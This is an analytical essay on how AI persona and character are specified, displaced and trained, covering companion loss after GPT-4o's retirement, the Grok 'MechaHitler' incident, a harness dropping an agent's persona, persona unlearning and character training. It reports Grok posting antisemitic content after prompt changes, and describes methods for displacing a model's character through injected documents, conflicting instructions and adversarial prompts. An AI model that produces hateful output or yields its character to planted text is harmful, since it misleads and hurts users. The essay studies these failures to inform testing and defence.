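- They had the companion describe its own style in detail, then pasted the description into ChatGPT's custom instructions whenever the style slipped. One user called this "voice DNA".
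- They built a custom version of ChatGPT with instructions for the companion's manner.
- They retold shared stories to the new model and kept up small daily rituals.

Users report conflicting results. One said that a ritual had carried the companion from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without a break. Another was grieving because the companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". A third reported that GPT-5 had said it was not the same being and would not pretend to be.

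The "voice DNA" method is sensible, and is about as close as users came to looking for a compact specification. But when GPT-4o describes a companion, it is likely to list what makes that companion distinctive, such as pet names or dry humour. It probably leaves out what it does in nearly every persona, such as how readily it agrees or how it responds to bad news. Those habits may have been most of what the user was attached to. Because GPT-4o has them by default, the description only needs to include them when it is used on GPT-5.

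Examples might recover more than a description here, since saved conversations contain those habits whether or not anyone noticed them. This fits the earlier finding that people's full answers predict them slightly better than a summary does. However, none of these studies compared the two methods on the same companion.

OpenAI tried to restore part of GPT-4o's manner. It says that feedback about GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added base styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A few settings can carry only a few bits of information, so they can make a model warmer but can't specify a particular user's companion.

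It isn't even certain what users had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested complaints that GPT-4o's successors were cold and concluded that empathy had not changed. If that is right, users who called the models cold may have been reacting to their tone, or to new limits on what they would do. Some users in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' study also complained about GPT-4o itself after its return. One found it much stricter and said that it would hardly go further than a kiss. OpenAI may have changed the model, or users may have been watching it more closely after losing a companion.

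All of this is weak evidence about how well text can restore a character. Dramatic stories are more likely to become top-ranked posts, and people whose companion transferred without trouble had less reason to post. The 1,482 posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts over nine days, and about 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to the model as a companion. The same person usually wrote the prompt, talked to the resulting character and judged whether it was the same companion.

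That person could also keep trying new prompts. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix it. Someone who tries thirty prompts and stops at the first good conversation may have found a better prompt, or may just have gotten a lucky sample.

These three studies also collected their posts before GPT-4o's final removal, so they don't cover the attempts in February 2026. The nearest later evidence comes from China, where several companies restricted or shut down companion services in 2026 as new regulations took effect. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, analysed 89 posts and more than 3,000 comments and replies. Users often had the same trouble with the conversation records they had kept, which did not necessarily restore shared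 memories or the familiar way of interacting.

### Voice, history and choices

People who say that a companion is back, or isn't, may be referring to its voice, its knowledge of their shared history, or the choices it makes. Each of these depends on the text and the model to a different extent.

Voice is probably the easiest part of a character to recover. But a familiar voice is weak evidence that the rest of the character is back, because one-line personas changed the tone of a model's advice more than its choices.

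The text used to bring back a companion character has to include its shared history with the user, because a model can't infer their past conversations from the character's name. At 5,000 tokens a day, a full record of six months of conversation comes to about 900,000 tokens. A summary fits more easily in the context window but may omit a conversation the user cares about.

The model may not speak as the character even when the history is in its context. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studied this in an AI agent that runs continuously inside a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. The harness sends the agent a "heartbeat" message on a schedule. The study began with an incident in which the agent stopped speaking as its persona and reverted to the identity of the harness.

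None of the 46 runs with the persona in the system prompt failed, not even an exact replay of the incident, so the heartbeat alone was not the cause. After Fraile Navarro removed the persona from the system prompt, rich conversation with a person could still sustain it, but a single heartbeat could end it. Some agents then kept chatting appropriately while identifying themselves as the harness. After the conversation had apparently recovered, only 1 of 18 agents without the system prompt still spoke as the persona, compared with all 17 that had kept it. Putting the description back restored the persona.

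Fraile Navarro calls the first condition a represented identity and the second an enacted one. The conversation still contained plenty of information about the persona, but the model no longer used "I" to mean that persona. Somebody who pastes old logs into a new chat could easily get the same result, a model that describes the companion in detail and in a friendly tone but doesn't speak as the companion. It makes sense to put a description in the system prompt as well as the logs in the conversation, and to ask the model who it is.

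Choices are likely to be the hardest to recover in a new model. Post-training determines much of what a model will agree to, and developers try to stop users from changing that with a prompt. The user who complained about kisses had a companion with the right name and presumably the right history, but it now refused things it used to do. No amount of "voice DNA" will fix that if the new model's training rules it out. (In some cases the developer will consider this an improvement.)

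A proper test of choices would change only the model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) holds the agent's external state fixed, replaces the model, and checks whether the agent still keeps a particular commitment. According to the paper, earlier studies had either followed one model over time or compared different models separately, and neither approach isolates the effect of replacing the model.

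Users may weigh voice, history and choices very differently. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) argues that after a change, people give more weight to the features that seem to identify the individual than to how many features survived. One person might accept a companion that has forgotten everything but still teases them in the right way, and another might not. The paper cites a 2013 experiment in which a robot's memory of earlier interactions affected how competent people thought it was, but did little to convince them that it was the same robot. An experiment lasting a few minutes may not tell us much about years with a companion, but this result is a reason to score voice, history and choices separately.

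### A controlled re-summoning test

An experiment could settle whether seeds describe a persona or only trigger one. It would need several seeds, control texts, several models, and judges who don't know which text produced which conversation.

1. Choose eight seeds that are supposed to produce different personas. For each persona, write a short profile from conversations its creator has already published, without using the seed.
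2. Make two controls for each seed. One contains the same words in random order, and the other is ordinary prose of the same length about something like gardening. Add one condition with no text at all.
3. Run every condition 20 times on each of four models, in fresh sessions with memory turned off. Include a model whose training data ends before these personas appeared.
4. Ask the same questions in every session. Some should be about everyday matters, and some should require a choice on which the personas would differ.
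5. Remove names, symbols and any phrases copied from the seeds, and shuffle the transcripts.
6. Have judges decide whether each transcript contains a mystical persona at all, and then which of the eight profiles it fits best.

That makes 25 conditions and 2,000 sessions, which a small team could manage. Adding mystical prose that describes no particular persona would also test whether the subject alone is enough.

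The first judgement measures how often a text brings out the general type, and the second measures whether the text determines the individual.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Gardening prose works as well as the seeds | The model enters the state by itself |
| Shuffled seeds work as well as intact ones | The vocabulary is enough |
| Only intact seeds work, but judges can't match them to profiles | The seeds trigger one shared state |
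| Judges can match them to profiles | The seeds carry information about individual personas |

We can also estimate how much information gets through. Picking one of eight equally likely personas takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If judges choose the right profile with probability $a$, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other seven, the information that they recover from each transcript is

$$I = 3 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{7}$$

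| Correct matches | Bits recovered |
|---|---|
| 12.5% (chance) | 0 |
| 25% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| 100% | 3 |

Judges could identify the persona correctly half the time, four times the rate expected by chance, and still recover only a fifth of the information needed to identify it. The true fraction could be higher, since judges may miss real differences. The prion analogy is a good one if only half a bit of a 100-token seed affects which persona appears, because the whole seed takes up to 1,700 bits to store.

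Comparing models matters as much as comparing texts. If a seed works on only one model, the persona probably comes from that model. If it produces the same individual on all four, the persona more likely comes from the text, unless it appears in all the models' training data. The comparison includes the model with older training data to check for this.

A simpler version would work for companions. A tester would give the new model either the owner's saved description or somebody else's, with the names changed to match, and the owner would talk to each version without knowing which is which. The other person's description serves the same purpose as the randomly assigned specifications in Gulaya's study. An owner who was guessing would have only about a 1% chance of picking the right one in at least nine of ten such pairs. In the first round, neither description should include facts about the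 relationship, or the owner will recognise the history instead of the character. A second round can add the saved logs, and a third can replace conversation with choices that the companion has faced before.

The owner should also do the test on the old model while it still exists, to get the $s_{\text{full}}$ that is missing for Sydney.

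## Testing how easily other text replaces the character

A stranger revived Sydney with 160 words on a web page, inside a product whose owner had spent weeks suppressing that persona. So a developer with a good short specification also needs to know how much text would displace the character, and where that text could come from.

### Four sources of text

Text that changes a character can reach a model from four places:

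- The deployer writes the system prompt and can also damage it. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*
- The user can ask for another character openly, or supply facts that add up to one.
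- The model's earlier replies count as evidence about who is speaking, so one slip makes the next more likely.
- Documents include web pages, emails and the output of tools. Strangers write many of them.

Developers usually train models to rank these sources, with the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tests this ranking, in part with conflicting personas. The higher-ranked source assigns one persona and the lower-ranked source another, and the model has to introduce itself. A judge model then decides which persona the introduction resembles more. The test's other conflicts are over output format, the choice of task and an access code.

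Averaged over all four kinds of conflict, GPT-5 kept about 97% of the score it got without a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 61% and Qwen3 30B about 21%. Conflicts between the system prompt and the user were the hardest. These averages don't measure how well the models keep a persona specifically, and a self-introduction tests the character's name and voice more than its choices.

Even when a system prompt wins a conflict, it may win because it comes first, sits inside special markers or reads like a policy, rather than because of its rank. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated these factors by sending the same instructions in different places to 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the first won 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, but it won only 23% to 63% of the time when each had its own message.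 An operator's instruction sent first lost most of its conflicts with later instructions in every Qwen model, while OpenAI's gpt-oss mostly followed the operator when it acted at all.

These instructions were about things like file names, so personas may behave differently, but any test still has to account for the order of the text. By a keyword count, the models mentioned the conflict or hedged about it in at most 3% of replies, so a developer can't rely on a model to report that two sources disagree.

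*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when a text's style suggests one speaker and its markers indicate another, the model's internal representation mostly follows the style. A document written like a system prompt may therefore gain some of a system prompt's influence.

### Grok in July 2025

Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies publicly. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic memes and called itself "MechaHitler". The web page *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's statement explaining what had happened.

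According to xAI, an update to the software around the model went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. It added eleven lines of outdated instructions to what the model received. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m., after 16 hours. To find the cause, its engineers removed instructions and tested again, much like the procedure for shortening a description. They blamed three lines, which told Grok to:

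- tell it like it is, without fear of offending politically correct people;
- understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply;
- reply like a human, keep it engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contained.

The three lines total 55 words, and none of them describes a Nazi. The first removes a reason to hold back. The second makes Grok's character depend on whoever wrote the post, so the thread supplies the rest of the specification. The third discourages refusals, since they are seldom engaging. xAI said the lines led Grok to set aside its core values to engage users, and to reinforce leanings that users had already triggered in the same thread, including hate speech. Grok's own replies in a thread would then have added to the evidence of which character it was playing.

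Bigelow and colleagues' equation adds up log odds, so two harmless-looking pieces of text can combine like this. Suppose a hateful persona starts with log odds of −7, and the extra lines and a hateful thread each add 4. The table gives the resulting probability of the persona.

| | Ordinary thread | Hateful thread |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 0.1% | 5% |
| Prompt with the extra lines | 5% | 73% |

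A developer who tested the new prompt only on ordinary posts, or hateful posts only with the old prompt, would never see the 73%.

xAI deleted the added instructions, reran the posts and threads that had triggered the worst replies, and added monitoring and checks before release. It also published the new system prompt. That prompt still tells Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided that empirical evidence supports them, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out.

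### What xAI's account can establish

xAI said that the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model. If so, the weights were the same before and during the incident, and the added text was enough to make the difference. That doesn't make the weights irrelevant. Another model might have received the same lines and the same posts and still declined to praise Hitler. Two experts whom Czopek consulted pointed to Grok's training as well as its instructions, and one of them noted that xAI had trained it partly on posts from X.

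The statement omits how many replies the engineers generated in the removal tests, whether they removed lines one at a time or together, and how often the bad behaviour remained. In the example above, removing either the added lines or the hateful thread would have nearly eliminated the bad behaviour, so a successful removal doesn't show that the removed text was the only cause.

xAI made other changes to Grok in the same week. Over the weekend of 4 July, it had already added the advice about politically incorrect claims to Grok's public prompt. On 9 July, the day after the shutdown, it replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, so a comparison of Grok before and after the repair may involve two different models. xAI also said that none of its other services had the problem, which supports its explanation, but those services also weren't replying to threads on X.

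Some of the evidence doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that users manipulated an overly compliant bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. Ha's *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts* (2025) reports that the historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified". Grok can't have copied hatred from a thread that contained none, although the line about offending people might have been enough by itself to produce such replies.

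A company also has an interest in blaming old code rather than training, because it can delete code much faster than it can undo training. The three lines probably contributed a great deal, since xAI had access to the system and named specific text, but exactly how much is unknown. Measuring the old model's reply rates for the four combinations in the table would largely settle the question.

### The meme comes back

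The incident soon produced a meme about "MechaHitler", which Grok 4 found when users asked for its surname, because it had none and searched the web for one. Willison (2025) documented xAI's fix, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI also changed how Grok handled questions about its opinions, which had led it to look up what Musk or xAI thought.

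New models could imitate Sydney only after news coverage of it had entered their training data. A model with a search tool can find reports of its own worst behavior within a week of the event, even if no one intends an attack. The repair instructs Grok to represent the identity it already knows, which works only to the extent that the weights and the rest of the prompt specify one.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

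A character can also disappear because its description is no longer in the prompt. In the February 2026 incident behind Fraile Navarro's study, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, responded to a greeting as if Paul were somebody else. It also denied that it could message its user on Discord, where they were talking. Fraile Navarro traced the incident to the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and memory. The harness put the persona in the system prompt when a session started but left it out when the session resumed. In a test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history stayed intact.

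The main experiment reproduced this fault. Each session received 1, 3, 7 or 15 scheduled "heartbeat" messages and then the user's original greeting. The system prompt contained the persona either on every turn or only on the first. Fraile Navarro counted three signs of failure: the agent used the code word for acknowledging a heartbeat in its reply, did not recognise that the user was talking to it, or treated Paul as another person.

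At least one sign appeared in 37 of 40 sessions without the description and in none of 20 with it. All ten sessions with only one heartbeat showed a sign. Further heartbeats did not raise the rate, but they changed how the agent failed. After one heartbeat, half of the replies were bare acknowledgements, whereas after 15 the agent explained in sentences that the message wasn't for it.

The missing text included the heartbeat instructions and details of the Discord channel as well as the persona. Restoring everything except an explicit mention of Discord still fixed the problem in all ten sessions tested, so the loss of that mention is an unlikely cause. In another follow-up, a persona-rich human conversation replaced the heartbeats, and the model didn't treat Paul as someone else in any of the 20 sessions. But that conversation contained much more about Paul than a heartbeat does, so we can't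 tell whether the problem comes from the heartbeats being automated or from their lack of content.

Fraile Navarro asked some agents to say who the user was talking to, in order to separate enacting a persona from talking about it. An agent that answered "Paul", with Opus 4.5 "under the hood", counted as enacting the persona because it named Paul as the speaker. An answer that the speaker was Claude and that Paul was the bot's name did not count. He wrote this scoring rule after the coders had disagreed about mixed answers, and it produced the earlier figures of 1 in 18 recovered agents and 17 in 17 controls. The original rule gave 0 in 18 and 15 in 17, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the change.

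The mistake is easy to miss. When the greeting left out the name Paul, none of ten agents treated Paul as another person, but all ten said they were Claude when asked. The delivery software would have made the mistake even easier to miss by silently dropping 9 of the 37 failed replies and removing the telltale code word from another 19.

No hostile text was involved. The harness's own prompt remained in the privileged position. The identity it suggested and the trained default were both Claude, so the agent may have gone back to either or both. The experiment covers one model and one harness, but other users later reported the same fault, and the harness now repeats the description on every turn by default.

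### Training a persona out

A developer can protect the intended character by keeping a description of it in place, and can also try to stop a particular persona from replacing it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, train a model so that a persona is hard to bring out even with a system prompt written to elicit it. For example, the model should no longer answer as a sycophant, though it may still be able to describe one.

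They call a persona inaccessible if its average strength stays below a small limit $\varepsilon$ for every prompt that requests it and every question that gives it an opportunity. With $\theta$ for the weights, $c$ for the prompt, $x$ for the question and $E_p$ for the average strength of persona $p$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the condition is

$$E_p(\theta; c, x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all such } c \text{ and } x$$

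Nobody can test every prompt, so experiments can refute this condition but can't confirm it.

Their method, PACE, uses pairs of answers to the same question, one in the unwanted persona and one in a desirable counterpart, such as a rude answer and a courteous one:

1. Find a direction for the persona from the two sets of answers, in nearly the same way as a persona vector.
2. Pick a layer where this direction separates the two kinds of prompt and where steering against it weakens the persona.
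3. Give the model a prompt that requests the unwanted persona and read its activations just before it starts to answer.
4. Change the weights so that these activations lie no further along the persona's direction than those for the desirable prompt, and otherwise point the same way.

Let $s^t$ be the position along the direction after the unwanted prompt, and $s^c$ the original model's position after the desirable one. Let $\phi$ be the angle between the parts of the two activations that remain once we remove that direction. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

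$$\max(0,\ s^t - s^c + m) + \lambda(1 - \cos\phi)$$

where $m$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. If $s^t$ is 7, $s^c$ is 2 and $m$ is 1, the first term is 6. It falls to zero once $s^t$ reaches 1, and pushing further earns nothing. The second term gives the model a sensible answer to move towards. Without it, or without the first term, the method did much worse in the one setting where Li and colleagues compared them.

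Training used 400 pairs per persona, and the tests used new questions and newly worded instructions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after training. A forgetting score of 100 means the judge saw no trace of the persona when the prompt requested it. General ability is the average score on four tests, which cover knowledge, maths, science questions and instruction following. It was 68.7 before training.

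| Persona | Forgetting | Quality of replies | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 → 100 | 70.2 → 93.0 | 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 → 93.6 | 65.0 → 56.5 | 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 → 100 | 74.1 → 93.2 | 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 → 100 | 73.5 → 91.9 | 64.3 |
| Evil | 64.1 → 100 | 63.7 → 82.3 | 66.1 |

These effects are large. Older unlearning methods, designed to remove facts or texts, often left the persona in place or broke the model. One of them got a forgetting score of 75 on the impolite persona, but only because the model was producing gibberish, which isn't rude. The judge could assess just 3 of its 250 replies.

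PACE also lowered Llama's average ability by 3 to 5 points, and scores on single tests fell further. Removing impoliteness took 10.5 points off Llama's instruction following and 13.9 off Gemma 4 12B's general knowledge. Some of the forgetting looks like evasion. When told to be condescending about a medical bill, the edited Llama replied that it couldn't give personal financial advice and offered general guidance. That reply scored 100 for forgetting and 50 for quality. Results were mixed for larger models, which Li and colleagues edited with small adapters. Sycophancy disappeared completely from Qwen3.8 27B, but the forgetting score for it reached only 52.8 in Gemma 4 31B.

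To test how firmly the personas had been removed, Li and colleagues had another model write text to add before and after each question, leaving the question and system prompt unchanged. The model made five attempts per question, using the replies to earlier attempts to improve later ones, and the worst result counted. Llama's score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination, but stayed above 91 for the other three. Scores held up well over five-turn conversations. On new questions and instructions that were not used to choose the settings, scores were between 95 and 100.

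Five attempts is a mild attack, though. Nobody tried filling the context with dozens of examples, which can bring out personas that post-training discourages. Li and colleagues propose the method for open-weight models, which users can retrain, but they didn't test the models after further training. Activation capping is easier to remove than PACE because anyone running the model can switch it off, but we don't know how much easier. Each PACE edit also covers only one named persona, and an attacker can choose another.

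### Testing the four sources

A developer can measure displacement by putting the same competing text in each source in turn:

1. Choose questions and tasks on which the intended character, the competing one and the default Assistant would all act differently.
2. Place the competing text in the user's message, in a saved reply and in a document. Also add it to the system prompt, to imitate a mistake by the deployer.
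3. In each source, try it before and after other text, and in more than one language.
4. Increase its length from one line to a page, then to many examples, and record the shortest version that displaces the character in half of the runs.
5. Repeat with neutral text of the same length, and with pairs of sources together, because Grok's trouble came from a combination.

The competing text should include harmless characters as well as harmful ones. If a model refuses to become a villain but readily becomes a cheerful pirate, its safety training is working and its character is still easy to replace.

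It takes many runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is low. Fraile Navarro's 20 sessions without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 1% takes 299 such runs. Even a 1% failure rate is high if attackers can retry, since someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Which source should prevail depends on what the text would change. Documents should inform the content of an answer but almost never change which character gives it. A user should be able to choose a voice within limits that the deployer sets, and a saved reply should have no authority of its own. Some products need a further rule for two personas with equal rank in one prompt, a case that *Silent Arbitration* (2026) examines. Giving the deployer priority would not have prevented the Grok failure, because the faulty lines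 came from the deployer.

### Noticing a change

With both Grok and Paul, the model received different text from what the developers believed they were sending. A program can detect this without judging any behaviour if it records the full prompt just before each call, compares it with the approved version and raises an alarm when a line is missing or new. This would have caught both faults at the first affected message.

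Behaviour also needs checking on the product people use. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how strongly Grok 4 endorsed a piece of pseudo-science in October 2025. On the website, the score at first averaged 33 and varied widely, but two weeks later it had settled around 71, with no announced change of version. Through the developer interface it averaged 24.8 both times, so anyone monitoring only that interface would have missed the change.

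A useful routine is to run the probes from a drift test on copies of some live conversations, and to include a question about who is speaking. A developer with access to activations can also monitor the Assistant Axis, which takes little compute. But Lu and colleagues saw large movements along it in ordinary conversations about emotional problems, so an alarm based only on the axis would often go off without an attack.

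Developers can also try to strengthen the character inside the context. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026) tested example answers that fit the original persona, warnings about manipulation, and rewording of suspicious input. These defenses all take up context or alter what the user wrote, so they should count toward the specification's length and be included in the tests.

### The role-play that resistance prevents

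A defence that blocks every change from the model's default character also blocks the useful changes that users request. A novelist may want a cruel narrator, a trainer may want a rude customer for staff to practise on, and the simulated students with ADHD are meant to help teachers learn.

Li and colleagues found that edited models could mostly still play the desirable counterpart, but they didn't test whether the models could write a convincing villain. Their judge's rules explicitly exclude dark fiction from the evil persona, so the method isn't meant to remove the ability to write it. It may do so anyway, and the four ability tests wouldn't show this. A developer should therefore also test the defended model on legitimate role-play requests, and report how many it fulfils alongside how many attacks it resists.

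It may also be possible to protect only part of the character. A user who asks for Lestat mostly wants his voice and history, and the model can supply both while keeping the Assistant's limits on helping with a murder. That means testing voice and choices separately, and accepting a change in voice as long as the choices remain as the deployer specified. Even that is too strict for the rude customer, because the trainee needs someone who chooses to be unreasonable. The deployer has to permit that persona by name and test it like any other character.

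## Training the character in, and weighing training against context

Paul disappeared because his description dropped out of the prompt. A developer can prevent that by training the character into the weights, where a fault in the surrounding software can't remove it. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert ranks prompting, steering and training in increasing order of effect and effort, and writes that prompting "gets shockingly far, but not stable".

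Anthropic has trained Claude's character as a separate step since Claude 3 in 2024, but AI companies have published few details of how they do this. In late 2025, a researcher got a Claude model to reproduce long passages of a document describing Claude's character, and Anthropic confirmed that it had trained models on the document. So training can put the text of a specification into the weights, as well as the behaviour it describes.

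### From ten sentences to a trained character

Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and colleagues published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained 11 characters into each of three small post-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The characters include a sarcastic assistant, a poetic one, one that apologises for everything, one devoted to human flourishing, and one that hides malice in plausible advice.

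For each character, the procedure was:

1. Write a constitution by hand. This is a list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous character, for example, isn't afraid to tease people gently.
2. Give the constitution to a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, in its system prompt, and have it answer a set of questions in character. The small model answers the same questions without the constitution.
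3. Train the small model to make the in-character answers more likely and its own plain answers less likely.
4. Put the constitution in the small model's prompt and have it write 10,000 texts about itself, such as diary entries, biographies and letters to an earlier version of itself.
5. Have two copies of it talk to each other for ten turns, and repeat this 2,000 times.
6. Remove the constitution from these 12,000 texts and train the model on them.

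The last three steps add introspective data, in which the model fills in details of the character that the constitution left out. Llama's haiku are one example of the difference this can make. The original model nearly always wrote about things like snow and moonlight. The humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after step 3, but after step 6 it compared its thoughts to popcorn. Maiya and colleagues don't know exactly why introspection helps.

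Training the character in frees up the context but makes the specification much longer. At roughly 25 tokens a statement, a constitution is about 250 tokens long, or 4,250 bits at the full rate. The two rounds of training use about 14 million tokens. For a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of the size used contains 524,288 numbers, or 8.4 million bits. A program could store the constitution instead and repeat the training, but it would also need GLM 4.5 Air, which isn't part of the small model.

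### Which traits the model picks

Maiya and colleagues measured revealed preferences to avoid relying on self-reports. A system prompt names two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and has the model adopt one without revealing its choice. The model then answers an ordinary user's message, and a judge model decides which trait the answer shows. They calculated Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, from 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits. A trait gains points when the model picks it, and more when it beats a highly rated trait.

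Training changed more than the traits the constitutions mention. The loving and flourishing characters both became less arrogant, but the loving one was gentler and the flourishing one cared more about ethics and was less sycophantic. The constitutions describe only the desired behaviour, so the models must have inferred which traits to avoid.

The three models also became more alike. The average rank correlation between their trait scores rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Part of this rise may come from how it was measured. Most traits started with similar scores, so chance strongly affected their order, and training spread the scores out. All three models also learned from the same teacher, which then served as the judge.

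### Trained characters against prompts and steering

The comparison with other methods is unusually fair, because the system prompts and steering directions came from the same constitutions as the training. Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the 11 characters, then asked the models to drop their character and checked whether the classifier could still recognise it.

Models given a character in the system prompt often reverted to the ordinary helpful Assistant. Steered characters held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Trained characters held up best on average, and adding the introspective data improved on step 3 alone. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model wrote the next. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen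 and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the introspective data, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

These results show that the trained character has become the models' default, but they are weaker evidence that context can't displace it. An instruction to stop role-playing directly contradicts a prompted role, but a trained model may not represent its character as a role at all. Some instructions were only to use a neutral tone, which is a reasonable request, so a model that stays sarcastic is also failing to follow instructions. Nobody tested whether a long run of examples of a different character would displace the trained one.

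The judge also compared pairs of answers for coherence, given the intended character. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model.

| Trained character against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Training without introspection | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Gemma's 56.5% has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it is compatible with no difference. The judge was also the teacher, so it may score answers that resemble its own higher. This can't fully explain the results, because the models trained only on its answers lost to those also trained on introspective data.

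Training the loving and flourishing characters changed most scores on five standard tests only slightly. The largest drop was in Qwen, which lost about seven points on a test of truthfulness. The malicious character did much worse, and Llama's general knowledge score fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, probably because that character's constitution calls for misleading information. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied prompting in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. Persona prompts improved the depth of expert content but lowered strict instruction following by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. Maiya and colleagues didn't test instruction following, so we can't tell which method harms performance more.

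### When a trained model stops needing the description

*Point of Order* trained Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and gpt-oss 120B on transcripts of real hearings and meetings from the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, a Virginia school board and a district council in New Zealand. The models had to speak as particular judges and councillors in simulated meetings.

The full system prompt contained a description of the person, examples of their remarks, a numerical profile (such as how often they ask questions), the meeting's topics and participants, and an instruction to speak as that person. The researchers removed parts of it and measured the fool rate, the share of generated remarks that a classifier labels as the real speaker's.

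| System prompt | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| No numerical profile | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| No examples | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| No description, examples or profile | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| No topics | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The trained models without a prompt matched the untrained ones with the full prompt. With a prompt, they no longer needed the description of the person, but they still needed information about the meeting. Some of the extra detail made them worse, perhaps because a rule about how often to ask questions conflicted with what they had already learned. The classifiers accepted only 68% to 95% of the real speakers' remarks, so 0.80 is about as high as we could expect.

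The untrained models also did just as well without the description, given only the speaker's name and the setting, even though the paper's main text says that removing the persona information sharply lowered their scores. So the description may have been poor, or the classifier may respond mostly to subject matter. Training made the models plausible more easily than it made them distinctive. On a harder measure, identifying which of the speakers made each remark, the score was 0.23 for the untrained models and 0.39 for the trained ones with the full prompt.

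### How far a trained trait spreads

A developer trains a model on some situations and deploys it in others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait's rate in one domain predicts its rate in others. They trained five models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or sycophantic answers about law or medicine. Then they measured the same trait in domains such as cooking, home repairs and finance.

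Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the share of answers that show the trait in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the share in another domain. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, they found that

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6. If half the answers in the training domain show the trait, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and the formula predicts 31% elsewhere. If 84% show it, $\Phi^{-1}(0.84)$ is about 1 and the formula predicts 54%.

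Each pair of domains has its own line, and different models and training settings mostly fell near it. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line without one model and used it to predict that model's rates, the median share of variance explained was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo 3, whose slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

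Common ways of limiting what a model learns, such as smaller adapters, hardly changed the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by weakening the trait in the training domain too. But training only the last three layers made unsafe advice spread less from medicine to home repairs than training only the first three, with slopes of 0.37 and 0.63 respectively. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy, which appeared about as often in other domains as in the training domain.

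This can help anyone training a character estimate from a few measurements how far a trait is likely to spread. But these are single traits, and both are undesirable. Nobody has shown that a character with ten traits, some of which conflict, spreads along ten such lines.

### A fair comparison of training and context

None of these experiments fully separates the influence of training from that of context. A better design uses the same model with and without the training, and gives each version a supporting prompt, no prompt and an opposing prompt. This makes six combinations:

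1. Choose situations in which the target character, the default Assistant and a rival character would all act differently.
2. Train one copy of the model on the target. Train another on the same amount of neutral dialogue, and use that as the untrained version.
3. Write the supporting and opposing prompts at the same length and in the same form. Add a neutral text of that length as a check.
4. Run all six combinations on the same situations, and record how often the model acts as the target would.
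5. Convert these shares to log odds and compare the effect of each prompt in the two versions.

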